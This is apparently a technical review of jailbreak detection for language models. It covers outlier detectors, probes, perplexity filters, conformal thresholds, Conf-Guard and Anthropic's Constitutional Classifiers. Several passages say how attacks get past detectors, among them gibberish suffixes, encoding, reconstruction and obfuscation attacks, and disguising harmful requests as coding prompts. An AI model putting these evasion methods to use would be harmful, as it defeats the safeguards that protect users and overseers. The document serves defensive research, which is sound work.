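
On every model, MTK detects at least one attack family poorly, but not always the same one. RTV, which also uses Llama-3's activations, has different weaknesses. In its own tests, it caught every SAA and Zulu prompt but did worst on AutoDAN and PAIR. RTV's threshold came from curated prompts, so the two methods' detection rates are not directly comparable. Still, the choice of representation seems to determine which attacks are easy to detect.

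Detectors may flag some prompts only because they are disguised. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with encoded prompts. They trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. When they encoded only the harmful test prompts, using Base64 or one of two simple ciphers, the classifier's AUROC was 0.85–0.89. When they encoded the benign prompts as well, it fell to 0.50–0.52, no better than chance.

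### An AUROC of 0.918 with 0.2% detection

MTK caught only one of 500 SAA prompts on Llama-3, yet its AUROC for that family was 0.918. Both results are possible if the attacks' scores lie close together, just below the threshold. This sketch shows the idea with 100 benign prompts and 100 attacks:

```
Benign   <----------- 92 ----------->         <- 3 -> | <- 5 ->
Attacks                              <- 100 ->        |
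Score    low                                      threshold high
```

Each attack outranks 92 of the 100 benign prompts, so the AUROC is 0.92. But at a 5% false-positive rate, the five highest-scoring benign prompts determine the threshold, and no attack reaches it. A detector can have an AUROC of up to 0.95 and still catch no attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, or up to 0.99 and catch none at 1%.

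Tehabsim and colleagues point out that detection would be much higher if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.918, such curves would give a detection rate of about 63% at a 5% false-positive rate.

On Llama-2, the attacks' scores are so close together that a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many are detected. MTK's detection rate for SAA rises from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is 11 more false alarms among 500 benign prompts. An operator could detect many more SAA attacks by relaxing the limit slightly, but would have to know in advance to expect them.

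SAA prompts probably clump because they look unusually benign under MTK. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, even fewer malicious anchors rank ahead of the nearest benign ones for SAA prompts than for ordinary benign prompts. This is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues expected of jailbreaks. The isolation forest flags any rare pattern, so it can still give SAA prompts fairly high scores. But r cannot fall below 5.5, so many of these prompts may have almost the same trajectory.

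The probe also fails on SAA, but for a different reason on Llama-3. Its AUROC there is 0.586, so its scores barely separate these attacks from benign prompts, and no threshold would work well.

### Perplexity catches what the others miss

The original SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another set with 850 different requests, using the same template and published suffixes. MTK's detection rates were similar, at 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed the suffixes, MTK caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but still only 6.7% on Vicuna. On the two Llama models, the near-gibberish suffixes therefore gave the prompts more normal outlier scores.

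A perplexity filter can detect the same string. At the 1% limit, windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, and 25.2% on Vicuna. The probe caught none on any of the four models.

Windowed perplexity is weak on fluent attacks, and its average detection rate over the 12 families was only 8.5% to 17.1% at the 1% false-positive limit. It is still a useful addition to the probe. On Llama-2, a filter that flagged a prompt when either method did would catch every SAA prompt. This would raise the average detection rate from 36.3% with the probe alone to at least 44.6%, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.8%.

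### Changing the anchors

MTK's code has a fixed random seed for each model, which determines the anchors it draws, the attack prompts it tests and how it builds the forest. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the tests with about 50 seeds. By average AUROC, the published seed ranked first on three models and second on Llama-2. The comparison with the probe therefore shows MTK at close to its best. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why the published seeds ranked so high.

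The average AUROC changed little between seeds, but detection rates for individual families varied widely. On Mistral, MTK's detection rate for SAA was 100% with the published seed, but the median across seeds was 30.3%. Using the median for SAA alone would lower MTK's average on Mistral at the 5% limit from 60.8% to 55.0%, compared with 50.6% for the probe. Even when the researchers redrew only the anchors and kept the test prompts and the forest's randomness fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

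They then replaced 200 of the malicious anchors with SAA-style prompts, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. They refitted the forest and reset the threshold each time. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, then the average for the other 11 families.

| Anchors | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
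| Original | 4% / 61% | 0.2% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| 200 replaced with ordinary requests | 0% / 56% | 0.2% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 1% / 56% |
| 200 replaced with SAA-style prompts | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

Adding SAA examples to the anchors solved the SAA problem on Llama-3 and Vicuna and reduced it on Llama-2, but made detection of the other families somewhat worse. The average over all 12 families rose by only one to three points on these models. On Mistral, adding the examples made detection worse for every group in the table and lowered the overall average by about 35 points. An operator therefore cannot assume that adding examples of a new attack will improve detection, even of that attack.

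This experiment also makes MTK more like a learned classifier, since its features now depend on examples of a known attack. The forest still learns only from benign trajectories, which may be why the effect is hard to predict. Training a classifier on labelled SAA prompts would directly optimize it to give them high scores, but MTK has no such objective, and the new anchors also change the trajectories of benign prompts.

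Very small changes to the anchors can also matter. Three badly formatted entries from PKU-SafeRLHF were among the malicious anchors for Llama-2, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws, MTK's AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the anchors included more of these entries (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious anchors lowered the AUROC, so some of MTK's ability to rank SAA prompts came from the formatting errors.

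Zhang and colleagues had concluded that MTK works well with many choices of anchors. On Llama-2, they measured an average AUROC of 0.88 across nine combinations of benign and malicious datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The SAA results show that detection can change greatly even when AUROC is stable.

### Harmful intent and successful jailbreaks

All of these detection rates count attack prompts, including those the protected model would have refused anyway. An operator may care more about attacks that succeed. Luo and colleagues tested whether a score that detects harmful intent also detects whether an attack succeeds.

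They wrapped each of 100 harmful requests in one of five kinds of jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered both the plain and the wrapped versions, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The wrappers raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. The attention-based classifier described above separated harmful requests from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.936 without wrappers and 0.803 with them.

Among the 100 wrapped requests, the score ranked attacks in the wrong order. Its AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220, so in 78% of pairs the failed attack had the higher score. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, the filter did the following:

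| | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 31 | 4 |
| Passed | 42 | 23 |

The filter reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. It blocked 2.6 times as many otherwise successful attacks as random flagging would have at the same false-positive rate. But nearly 90% of all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a wrapper may weaken the features that signal harm inside the model while separately making the model more likely to comply. A detector that reads the same model would then miss the prompts that the model fails to refuse. Their evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. Llama Guard, a separate model, did not rank the attacks in the wrong order, but its AUROC of 0.507 was no better than chance. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, the AUROC was 0.625 for Llama Guard, 0.359 for the attention-based score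 and 0.487 for perplexity.

The reversal also appeared on Qwen, and with several automated attacks on Llama. The result on Mistral was close to chance. Mistral complied with 68% of the harmful requests even without a wrapper, so the wrappers could add little. Luo and colleagues did not test MTK, whose features might behave differently.

Training on a different label largely solved the problem. A classifier trained on the same internal features, but labeled by whether each attack had succeeded, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.930. Its AUROC was 0.875 on a kind of wrapper left out of training and 0.725 on WildJailbreak. These figures are uncertain because the main test included only 27 successes, and a second automated judge confirmed only 14 of them.

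Attack success is also hard to label. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labeled harmful and found that only three contained harm that someone could act on, so they counted attack prompts instead of harmful answers.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared MTK with the learned classifier Prompt Guard 2 on attacks that had succeeded against an unprotected Llama-2. MTK blocked 39.7% of these attacks and Prompt Guard 2 blocked 30.4%. The test used only attack prompts, so it does not show which detector would raise more false alarms.

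The best label depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. Harmful intent is the better label for an operator who wants to identify users attempting attacks, since a failed attempt is still informative. Attack success is more useful for a filter meant only to prevent harmful answers. However, a classifier trained on success has to be retrained for each model it protects. The same 100 wrapped requests succeeded 27% of the time on Llama, 70% on Mistral and 10% on Qwen.

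## Conformal thresholds and combined scores

MTK and the linear probe both flagged more than twice as many real users' prompts as their thresholds were meant to allow. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others began developing in the late 1990s, choose a threshold with a proven limit on the error rate. They work with any score, whether it comes from an outlier detector or a learned classifier. They do not make the score better at separating attacks from benign prompts, and the proof depends on an assumption about live traffic that can easily fail.

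### The conformal p-value

Suppose an operator has a finished detector and a separate set of n benign calibration prompts. The conformal p-value of a new prompt x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

and the filter flags the prompt if p(x) is at most α. With 999 calibration prompts, four of which score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A filter with a 1% limit on false positives would flag this prompt. The p-value is not the probability that the prompt is benign. It measures how rarely benign prompts score this high.

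The limit follows from *exchangeability*, the assumption that reordering the calibration prompts and a new benign prompt would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. If there are no ties, the new prompt's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. Its p-value is at most 0.01 only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens 1% of the time. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they make the filter more lenient. The limit holds whatever the score measures. A detector that assigned random scores would also meet the 1% limit, but it would catch only 1% of attacks.

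With n calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the filter needs at least 99 prompts to flag anything at a 1% limit and at least 999 at a 0.1% limit.

The added 1 in the formula matters most when the false-positive limit is strict. With 200 calibration prompts and a 1% limit, the conformal rule puts the threshold at the second-highest score. A new benign prompt has a 2 in 201 chance of scoring above it, or just under 1%. An operator who left out the added 1 would put the threshold at the third-highest score, since two of the 200 prompts, or 1%, lie above it. The expected false-positive rate would then be 3 in 201, or about 1.5%.

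### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The limit is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. If one particular set happens to contain few high-scoring prompts, the threshold will be too low for as long as the operator uses it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the true false-positive rate varies. If scores are continuous, it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For a 1% limit, this works out as follows:

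| Calibration prompts | Range of the true FPR in 90% of cases | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.05% to 3.0% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 0.2% to 2.35% | 9% |
| 999 | 0.5% to 1.6% | Under 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% to 1.4% | Under 0.1% |

With 200 calibration prompts, the true rate is above 1% in about 40% of cases. An operator who wants more certainty can choose a stricter threshold. With 1,000 prompts, the ordinary rule sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Using the sixth-highest instead gives a 93% chance that the true rate is below 1%. With 200 prompts, even using the highest score gives only an 87% chance.

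Those figures apply to a single threshold that the operator fixes in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold at all thresholds at once, with a probability the operator chooses. For 1,000 calibration prompts and a probability of 90%, their adjustment raises an ordinary p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the filter catches fewer attacks.

A limit on the false-positive rate does not guarantee good precision. For a batch of m prompts, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false alarms to at most α. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the k prompts with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

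Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values requires a lot of calibration data when attacks are rare. Suppose a batch of 10,000 prompts contains ten attacks, and the operator wants at most 10% of flags to be false alarms. To flag ten prompts, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 10 × 0.1 / 10,000, or 0.0001. A conformal p-value can be that small only with at least 9,999 calibration prompts, and the detector has to score the attacks above practically all of them.

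Other ways of combining p-values fail because the p-values share a calibration set, which makes them dependent. Fisher's test, a standard way to check whether a whole batch looks normal, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that if a large batch has three times as many prompts as the calibration set, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. They also derive a correction.

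### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose 90% of the calibration prompts are everyday questions and 10% are about code. The threshold flags 0.5% of the everyday questions and 5.5% of the coding prompts, for an overall false-positive rate of 1%. If coding prompts grow to half of all traffic, that rate rises to 3%, although neither kind of prompt has changed.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) corrects for such changes by training a second classifier to estimate which group a new input belongs to, then giving more weight to calibration examples from that group. In the example above, the method would compare a coding prompt mainly with other coding prompts, and the threshold for them would rise until it flagged about 1% instead of 5.5%.

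They prove that this restores the guarantee if the group classifier's probabilities are accurate enough and live traffic is a new mixture of the same groups. The method does not help with a kind of prompt that was absent from the calibration set. When the groups are unknown, they instead weight calibration examples by how similar their embeddings are to the new input's, but they have no proof that this version keeps the guarantee. They ran experiments on image classification and on detecting false statements by language models.

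Reweighting could also help attackers get past a prompt filter. It gives a more lenient threshold to groups whose benign prompts tend to score high, so if coding prompts are one such group, an attacker might disguise a harmful request as a coding prompt.

### Using known attacks without losing the guarantee

The calibration set for a limit on false positives contains only benign prompts, but an operator may also have examples of attacks. The operator can train a two-class model on both kinds of prompt and apply the conformal rule to its score. *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) shows that a one-class model, which learns only from normal examples, can detect more outliers than a two-class model, especially if the data have many dimensions and there are few labelled outliers.

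Their method combines two p-values. The first, u₀, compares the new example with held-out normal examples. The second, u₁, compares it with held-out outliers, so it is low if the example is unlike the known outliers. The combined score is the ratio

r = u₀ / u₁

A low ratio is suspicious. Here are two invented prompts:

| Prompt | u₀ | u₁ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly unusual, and similar to known attacks | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
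| Very unusual, and unlike known attacks | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |

An outlier score would rank the second prompt as more suspicious, whereas the ratio ranks the first much higher. The ratio helps if future attacks resemble the known ones. But an attack that uses a new technique could look like the second prompt, and using the labelled attacks would then make it harder to detect.

The ratio is not itself a valid p-value, because u₀ and u₁ depend on each other. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculate the ratio for every benign calibration example and rank the new example's ratio among them. If 6 of 999 benign prompts have a ratio of 0.08 or lower, the first prompt's final p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.007. The proof requires exchangeability only for benign examples, so the limit on false positives holds even if the labelled attacks are old or unrepresentative.

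The method of Liang and colleagues can also choose between one-class and two-class models. It picks the model with the largest gap between the median score of the known outliers and that of the normal calibration examples. The new example is counted among the normal ones in this calculation, so swapping it with any calibration example would not change the choice of model, and the limit on false positives still holds. An operator who instead keeps whichever model flags the most prompts will exceed that limit. On image data, the resulting p-values often detected nearly as many outliers as the best model chosen in hindsight, and sometimes more.

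One-class models sometimes rate outliers as more typical than normal examples, as Mahalanobis distance did with plainly worded harmful requests in the tests of T3. Model selection can also be used to correct this, since some labelled outliers are enough to detect the reversal and flip the sign of the score. Liang and colleagues tested the method on images and tabular data, not on prompts.

### Conformal limits with coarse scores

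In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied the basic conformal rule to language models that screen email. They assembled 39,935 messages from public collections. About 29% of the unwanted messages were phishing and the rest were spam. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted ones.

The study fine-tuned only BERT, a small language model, for the task. It asked the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to state a probability of phishing. Both are general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. The ordinary threshold in the table comes from a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. Both thresholds aim for a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

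| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: FPR | Unwanted email caught | Conformal threshold: FPR | Unwanted email caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the limit for all three models. But GPT-4o used only ten different scores, so no threshold gave a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%. Meeting the limit required the stricter threshold, which missed nearly half of the unwanted email. The problem is worse for guard models that answer only yes or no.

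Ties may also explain why the ordinary threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 missed its target by so much. If at most 1% of the validation emails had scored above it, that would be at most 17 emails, whereas 4% would be about 68, and chance cannot explain that gap. More likely, many emails shared the score at the threshold and the filter flagged all of them. If so, a validation threshold that handled ties correctly might have worked about as well as the conformal one.

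Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities, made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o. Neither method can separate emails with the same score. Averaging three randomised GPT-4o runs helped because it produced 105 distinct scores. At the conformal threshold, the averaged score caught 73.2% of unwanted email with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 28.5% for a single randomised run. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0%, but chance influenced 17% of the decisions.

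Bista and colleagues also propose a response for each range of p-values. The system would clear an email with p above 0.10, send one between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst, escalate one between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and block anything lower. If legitimate email is exchangeable with the calibration set, at most 0.5% of it gets blocked. Up to 10% could still need review, or about 5,000 emails a day for a company that receives 50,000.

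To test a change in traffic, they calibrated on legitimate email from one collection and tested on another. BERT's false-positive rate rose to 2.1% in one direction and GPT-4o's to 1.7% in the other. The paper gives a general bound. If the calibration and live distributions differ by a total variation distance of ε, the limit on the false-positive rate rises from α to α + ε. This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the earlier example, where coding prompts grew from 10% to 50% of traffic, ε is 0.4 if the two groups do not overlap. The bound would be 41%, but the actual false-positive rate was 3%.

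The high detection rates may not carry over to other email. A simple word-based classifier identified which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so the models may have relied partly on differences between collections.

### A limit on missed attacks

An operator may care more about missed attacks than false alarms. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reverses the usual procedure by calibrating on malicious conversations. The method is for attacks in which a user starts with innocent questions and gradually works towards a harmful one over several turns.

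Conf-Guard scores each turn and ends the conversation once a score crosses the threshold. One version checks the model's response before the user sees it, and the other checks only the user's prompt. The calibration data record when each malicious conversation first turned harmful.

Suppose the operator has 99 such conversations and wants to stop 90% of attacks in time. Each conversation's peak is its highest score up to and including the first harmful turn, and the filter stops the conversation in time if this peak reaches the threshold. Conf-Guard sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest peak, so it stops 90 of the 99 in time. If a new attack is exchangeable with these 99, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The new peak falls below the threshold only if it is one of the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time.

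The method requires the threshold to stop at least γ(n + 1) of the n calibration conversations, where γ is the share of attacks the operator wants to stop. Conversations in which the model refused every harmful request count as stopped, so the model's own refusals help meet the target.

This guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a filter that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. It also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 60 malicious conversations and a target detection rate of 90%, the same calculation as before gives a true miss rate between about 4% and 17% for nine out of ten calibration sets.

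### Adding an outlier score to a classifier

Conf-Guard can use a learned classifier, an outlier score or both. With the signs arranged so that high scores are suspicious, the two scores are

classifier score = log p(jailbreak)

outlier score = average distance to the 5 nearest benign turns

The probability comes from an existing guard model. The distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between embeddings, and the benign turns come from a reference set. The simplest combination adds the two scores. Here are two invented turns:

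| Turn | p(jailbreak) | Classifier score | Outlier score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.02 | −3.9 | 1.1 | −2.8 |

Turn B is much further from the benign turns, but turn A has the higher sum. If the embeddings have length 1, as they often do, no distance can exceed 2, whereas the logarithm has no lower limit. The classifier therefore tends to dominate the sum when it gives a turn a very low probability of harm. Zhang and colleagues tried other weights in preliminary experiments and found that the plain sum worked well.

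They also combine the two detectors' decisions instead of their scores:

- **Stop when either detector would.** Each detector has its own threshold, set to stop a share γ of attacks. Either one would be enough to meet the target, so the combination meets it too.
- **Stop only when both would.** Now an attack succeeds if either detector misses it. To stop 90% of attacks, each detector has to stop 95%, so that their misses add up to at most 10%. A variant called max-rank uses less strict thresholds if the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks.

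At the same γ, the first rule ends more benign conversations than either detector does alone. A fair comparison requires adjusting γ until the rules have the same false-positive rate.

### Results at 5% false refusals

Zhang and colleagues tested on human-made attacks and on attacks that language models generated using 13 known strategies. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the human-made attacks. For the rest, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 generated attacks against GPT-5. Each test used two versions of the responding model, one with its default behaviour and one instructed to comply at the end of an attack.

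The table shows the share of attacks that got past each filter when it ended 5% of benign conversations. "Best classifier" is the guard model that did best on that test. "Combined" is the version of Conf-Guard that did best on separate validation data. An attack gets past a filter that reads responses if the user sees a harmful answer, and past one that reads only prompts if the filter does not stop the first malicious prompt.

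| Attacks and responder | Reads responses: best classifier | Combined | Reads prompts only: outlier score | Best classifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made, compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% | 73.0% | 69.7% | 58.4% |
| Human-made, default | 31.4% | 19.8% | 76.7% | 69.8% | 61.6% |
| Gemini, compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% | 39.9% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini, default | 9.6% | 10.1% | 44.7% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
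| GPT, compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% | 23.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT, default | 5.8% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The combined filter did better than the best single classifier in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the default Gemini test, where the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark let through 20 of 208 attacks and the combined filter let through 21. All but one of the combined filters used WildGuard as their classifier, and most added the two scores.

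Combining WildGuard with the outlier score mostly produced tiny gains on machine-made attacks. When the filter read only prompts, the combination caught one more attack than WildGuard alone in each of the four tests. WildGuard was already far better than the outlier score in those tests, so the outlier score had little to add. On human-made attacks, the two were nearly equal and combining them helped much more, as one would expect if they miss different attacks.

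The gains on human-made attacks are also uncertain. The test with the compliant responder had only 89 attacks and 89 benign conversations. The difference between 56.2% and 47.2% is eight attacks, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points. A 5% limit on false refusals allows only four benign conversations to be refused, and the thresholds for this comparison come from the test conversations. At a 10% limit, WildGuard alone let through 36.0% of the attacks, and adding the outlier score made no difference.

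To keep false refusals at 5%, γ had to be 0.445, so the method guaranteed only that it would stop 44.5% of such attacks on average, though it stopped 52.8%. Even at 15% false refusals, every version let through at least 19% of the attacks, so an operator who needed to stop 90% of them would have to end more than 15% of benign conversations.

The combined filter did better than GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a filter, in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the exception, GPT-4.1 read only prompts and let through 26.7% of human-made attacks on the default responder, while the combined filter let through 40.7% at a similar false-refusal rate.

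### Where the benign reference turns come from

In the test on human-made attacks, the benign reference turns and the benign test conversations both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The attacks came from a different collection, written by people whose task was to break a model's safeguards. The outlier score could therefore do well by distinguishing WildChat from other sources, as T3 may have done with instruction datasets.

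In the machine-generated tests, a model wrote the benign reference and test conversations under the same instructions, which were to ask for information about a topic. The same model wrote the attacks under different instructions. This removes differences between human authors, but the outlier score may still partly detect which instructions the model received.

Some of this advantage is legitimate, because an operator can build a reference set from its own traffic, while a ready-made guard model is built without that traffic. But attackers on a real service may write more like its other users than these attackers did. Zhang and colleagues redrew the reference set ten times from the same source and found little change. A stronger test would use benign conversations from a source missing from the reference set.

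### Attack strategies missing from the calibration set

A limit on false positives depends only on benign prompts, so a new kind of attack cannot break it. Conf-Guard's limit on missed attacks is more fragile, because it requires future attacks to be exchangeable with past ones. Attackers have an incentive to change their methods, and they can drop strategies that the filter catches.

Suppose the threshold misses 10% of attacks that use known strategies but 50% of those that use a new one. If one attack in five uses the new strategy, the overall miss rate is 18%. If every attack uses it, the miss rate is 50%. Adding more calibration conversations that use known strategies would not help.

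Zhang and colleagues tested this by calibrating on 10 of their 13 strategies and attacking with the other three, including Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions. The target still held in most cases, but with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 as the classifier, for example, the filter sometimes stopped fewer attacks than the guarantee required. All 13 strategies came from published work, and the same model carried out all of them, so a new strategy from a different attacker could cause larger errors.

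### Updating the threshold during use

Online conformal methods adjust the threshold as prompts arrive, and some of their guarantees hold without exchangeability. Most of these methods require the correct label after each decision, which is rarely available to a prompt filter. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that refers a small, random share of prompts to a person or a stronger model for labelling and makes predictions for the rest.

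The prediction is the set of all labels whose probability is within a margin m of the highest. The test on prompts used 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. If a classifier gives probabilities of 0.55 to "safe", 0.30 to "fraud" and 0.15 to "privacy", the set is {safe} when m is 0.2 and {safe, fraud} when m is 0.3.

The method starts with a list of possible margins. Whenever it obtains a label, it works out how each margin would have done on that prompt. A margin earns nothing if its set would have left out the correct label. Otherwise it earns

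1 − m(1 − β)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. Smaller margins earn more, because they produce smaller sets. The method then picks margins at random, favouring those with the highest estimated totals. With a high β, wide margins lose little, so the method leans towards larger sets that are more likely to contain the correct label.

For a sequence of T prompts and M possible margins, the method asks for labels on an average share of 1/T^(1/3) of prompts. The expected share of prompts for which it makes a prediction that includes the correct label is at least

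β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

With 32 margins and 6,404 prompts, the method needs labels for about 5% of prompts, and the guaranteed share is 25 percentage points below β. With a million prompts, the gap shrinks to about 5 points, but the method still needs 10,000 labels, or 1% of the prompts.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix with a small classifier trained only on ordinary prompts. The classifier was right on 78.5% of ordinary prompts but 59.1% of adversarial ones. With β at 0.75 and 64 margins, the method produced label sets that included the correct label for 72.1% of adversarial prompts and contained three labels on average. Using eight margins raised the share to 77.6% but increased the average set size to almost six of the 14 labels.

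This guarantee applies to all labels together, so it limits neither false positives nor missed attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that labels everything safe is right 99.9% of the time. Larger prediction sets also leave more of the decision to the operator, who needs a rule for prompts whose set contains both "safe" and a risk label.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of prompts that an attacker fixes in advance, even if the attacker knows the classifier and the algorithm. It does not cover an attacker who sees which prompts get through and adjusts the next ones.

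## Classifiers in production: Claude and Gemini

The conformal rules in the previous section limit one error rate at a time. A company with a public chatbot has to keep both rates low and pay for checking every message. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they do this with learned classifiers.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The system guards against jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the response as the model writes it. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and prohibited content.

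Two classifiers need two thresholds. The team searched for the pair that

maximises detection(τ_prompt, τ_response)

subject to FPR on WildChat ≤ a and FPR on OR-Bench ≤ b

The team limits false alarms on the harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench as well as on real conversations from WildChat. Few WildChat conversations concern chemistry or biology, so a filter could meet a limit on WildChat alone and still refuse most students who ask about toxins. Searching over both thresholds together lets the team allocate the permitted false alarms to whichever classifier catches more attacks with them.

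The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and added about 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says these increases limited how widely Anthropic could deploy the system.

### Judging the prompt and response together

Cunningham and colleagues also found two kinds of attack that got past separate prompt and response classifiers. In a *reconstruction attack*, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless text and tells the model to assemble and answer it. For example, the pieces can be the return values of several functions in a program, so that the prompt looks like ordinary code. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the user has the model write in riddles or call chemicals "food flavourings". The response then looks harmless on its own,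 because only the prompt reveals what the words stand for.

Such tricks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one attack of this type lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. This gap suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt and then rechecks the whole conversation as the response grows. Unlike PROOD, which stops checking after 20 tokens, it can interrupt the response at any point, so a harmless opening doesn't help the attacker. It used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because a larger model had to process the responses.

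### A linear probe that reads every token

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations that the protected model already computes. They estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Like Fomin's probe, Anthropic's computes a weighted sum of activations, but it does so at every token and uses all layers. During training, it averages this sum over the last 16 tokens to give a smoothed logit z̄, so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag.

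Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, training would push up the scores of innocent openings. The loss therefore gives token t the weight

exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

If the smoothed logits at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, this weighting barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a benign exchange, nearly all of the penalty falls on the highest score, which is the one that would have interrupted the user.

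The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had excluded from training. With every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe stopped almost as many attacks as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. However, it flagged more benign scientific requests. Setting the threshold on WildChat does little to prevent this.

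Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe could correct more of the Haiku classifier's mistakes. The team chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights were nearly as good.

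### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

The final system is a *cascade*, in which a cheap detector decides which exchanges an expensive one should read. The probe monitors everything. If its score crosses a threshold, the Haiku classifier also reads the exchange, and the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

An exchange with a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 would end up at −0.25.

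The thresholds for the two stages of a cascade should be chosen differently. In an earlier cascade without a probe, Anthropic set the second stage's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat. It set the first stage's threshold by detection rate, so that the vast majority of known attacks would reach the second stage. The first stage can tolerate a high false positive rate because a false alarm there leads only to a second check.

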